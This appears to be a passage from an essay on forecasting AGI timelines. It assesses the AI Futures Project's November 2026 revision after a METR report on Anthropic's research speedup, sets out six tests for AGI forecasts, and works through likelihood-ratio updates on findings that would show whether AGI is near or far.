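On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its findings about Anthropic, the group moved its forecast dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" at some point in 2027, roughly meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August, Kokotajlo had put even odds on this happening before 2029. The forecasters give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is close to most definitions of AGI, will exist before 2028, so their medians for that milestone fall on both sides of the end of 2027.

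If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, as METR guessed, AI multiplied the pace by about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2). The group's August model had given this less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three. In one new calculation, the forecasters keep only the simulations that match this factor of 1.7, which gives a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. The date is later if the simulations must also match their estimate of 1.2 for May.

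This calculation takes METR's estimate as given. At the low end of METR's range, a total pace of 1.3, the same arithmetic gives a factor of only 1.2. A surprising measurement should also raise some doubt about the measurement. Suppose an estimate this high has a 60% chance of appearing if the true factor is at least 1.7, and a 15% chance if it is lower. Someone who fully trusted the August model would raise their probability that the factor is at least 1.7 from 4% to 14%. The forecasters have good reasons not to trust that model fully, so they should move further than this, but they have not justified moving as far as they did.

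Several of their other calculations also point to 2027 or 2028. One extrapolates from the recent pace of progress, another from staff reports of uplift, and a third from Anthropic's ratings of how much research its AI leads. All of these depend on data from one company.

### Six tests for an AGI date

An AGI date should come with a definition that people can later use to check whether AGI has arrived. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to make that prediction more precise before it could be judged true or false, then gave it about a 6% chance of coming true.

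Redwood Research also wished that Anthropic had made intermediate predictions. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2050 can make them as easily as one who expects it in 2027, by predicting what AI will still be unable to do in 2028. If the near-term predictions fail, readers can lower their confidence in the final date before it arrives.

A model should also predict data that its builder did not use. The two curves from titotal show why a close fit to the existing points isn't enough.

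Readers can test how much the endpoint affects the forecast date by requiring a time horizon ten times as long. If the time horizon doubles steadily every four months, this change delays the date by 13 months. If a forecaster can't justify choosing one of these endpoints over the other, the date is uncertain by at least that much.

The forecast should also be a full probability distribution. Brendan Halstead's version of the August model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which he lowered to 60% to allow for factors the model leaves out. His forecast also gives a 20% chance that it comes after January 2035, which a forecast of a single year would omit. New data won't necessarily narrow the range. The AI Futures Project expects to become slightly more confident if its dates stay the same or move earlier, but perhaps less confident if they move later, because the probability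 then spreads over more years.

Finally, forecasters should name the evidence behind their revisions and follow it in whichever direction it points. After GPT-5, Greenblatt extrapolated from a doubling time of 170 days and estimated that 80% reliability on month-long tasks was about four years away. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reversed an earlier expectation that progress would be slower in 2026 than in 2025, and named a past mistake.

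The table applies these tests to a short forecast and a long one.

| Test | AI Futures Project, November 2026: 35–65% for AI that automates all white-collar work before 2028 | Cotra, 2020: median of 2050 for transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Usable definition | Mostly, though people could dispute whether "all" work is covered | Yes, but growth figures would confirm it only afterwards |
| Near-term predictions | Many, at about 65–75% of the forecast pace | Three growth rates, two about right and one badly wrong |
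| Data not used in fitting | Poor: the August model gave under 4% to November's finding | Hardly possible, as no transformative AI exists to compare |
| Effect of the endpoint | Moderate for coding uplift, larger for time horizons | Very large: 17 powers of ten between the anchors |
| Full distribution | Yes, one for each forecaster | Yes |
| Explained revisions | Yes, though the latest rests mainly on one report | Yes, though not of the rate that was most wrong |

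The short forecast is easier to check because readers will know by the start of 2028 whether the milestone has arrived. But the forecasters assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so they could blame a miss on a slowdown. Cotra's median of 2050 can't be proved wrong that soon, but one of its main inputs has already turned out to be wrong. Both groups' models have recently underestimated the pace of progress, though the next versions won't necessarily do so.

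### A worked update

Readers can use likelihood ratios to update a forecast with new findings. For example, a reader might define AGI as a system that does nearly all office work as well as today's professionals, and give it a 20% chance of arriving within five years. The odds are then one to four, or 0.25. Suppose a laboratory then announces that its agents completed a month-long research project without help. If such a success has a 60% probability when AGI is within five years and a 20% probability when it is further off, the likelihood ratio is three. Multiplying the odds by three gives 0.75, which is a 43% chance.

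But laboratories mainly publish successes. Suppose this laboratory tried five such projects, each with the same chances of success, and would have announced any that worked. The probability of at least one success is 99% if AGI is near and 67% if it is far off, a ratio of only about 1.5. The odds that AGI is near become 0.375, which is a 27% chance. The unpublished results could even reverse the conclusion, because exactly one success in five is much more probable if AGI is far off and would lower the chance that it is near to under 5%. Interpreting a published success therefore requires knowing how many projects the laboratory attempted and whether it named the successful one in advance.

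Now suppose there was only one attempt, so the ratio of three is correct, and the same model then sets a record on a benchmark of research tasks. Taken alone, the record might also have a ratio of three. Multiplying the two ratios by the prior odds gives 0.25 × 3 × 3 = 2.25, or a 69% chance, which is too high because a model that can finish a month-long project was likely to do well on the benchmark anyway. Suppose that, given the first success, the record had a 90% probability if AGI is near and a 75% probability if it is far off. Its ratio is then 1.2, and the chance rises from 43% to 47%.

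Readers could make the same mistake with the November forecast, because Lifland and colleagues name METR's report on Anthropic as the biggest single reason they changed their minds. Readers who have already counted that report as evidence should count only what the forecasters add to it, such as a better analysis of how automation feeds back into progress.

### Findings that would separate near from far

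The table gives rough guesses for four things that could happen by the end of 2027, with AGI defined as in the worked example and "near" meaning within five years.

| Possible finding | Probability if near | Probability if far | Ratio if it happens | Ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new model breaks records on well-known benchmarks | 99% | 97% | 1.02 | 0.33 |
| OpenAI's agents complete 80% of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks alone (46% in October 2026) | 70% | 35% | 2.0 | 0.46 |
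| A model learns several unfamiliar office jobs, chosen by outsiders, from a new employee's instructions | 30% | 5% | 6.0 | 0.74 |
| Training compute doubles, but the top Epoch Capabilities Index score rises by less than five points in a year | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 1.19 |

If a model learned unfamiliar jobs by the end of 2027, a 20% chance of AGI within five years would rise to 60%. If none did, the chance would fall only to 16%, because models might well gain this ability later even if AGI is near.

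The length of ordinary research task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time has hardly changed so far. If it starts to double every few months, one of the better arguments for a distant AGI date will no longer hold. If it is still flat at the end of 2027, despite better models and far more computing power, forecasts that extend METR's trend line to AGI will look considerably weaker.

AGI would also look nearer if agents began to supply most of the important research ideas. It would look further away if engineers wrote code faster but the models didn't improve any faster. If governments or laboratories deliberately slowed development, slow progress would no longer be good evidence that AGI is technically far away.
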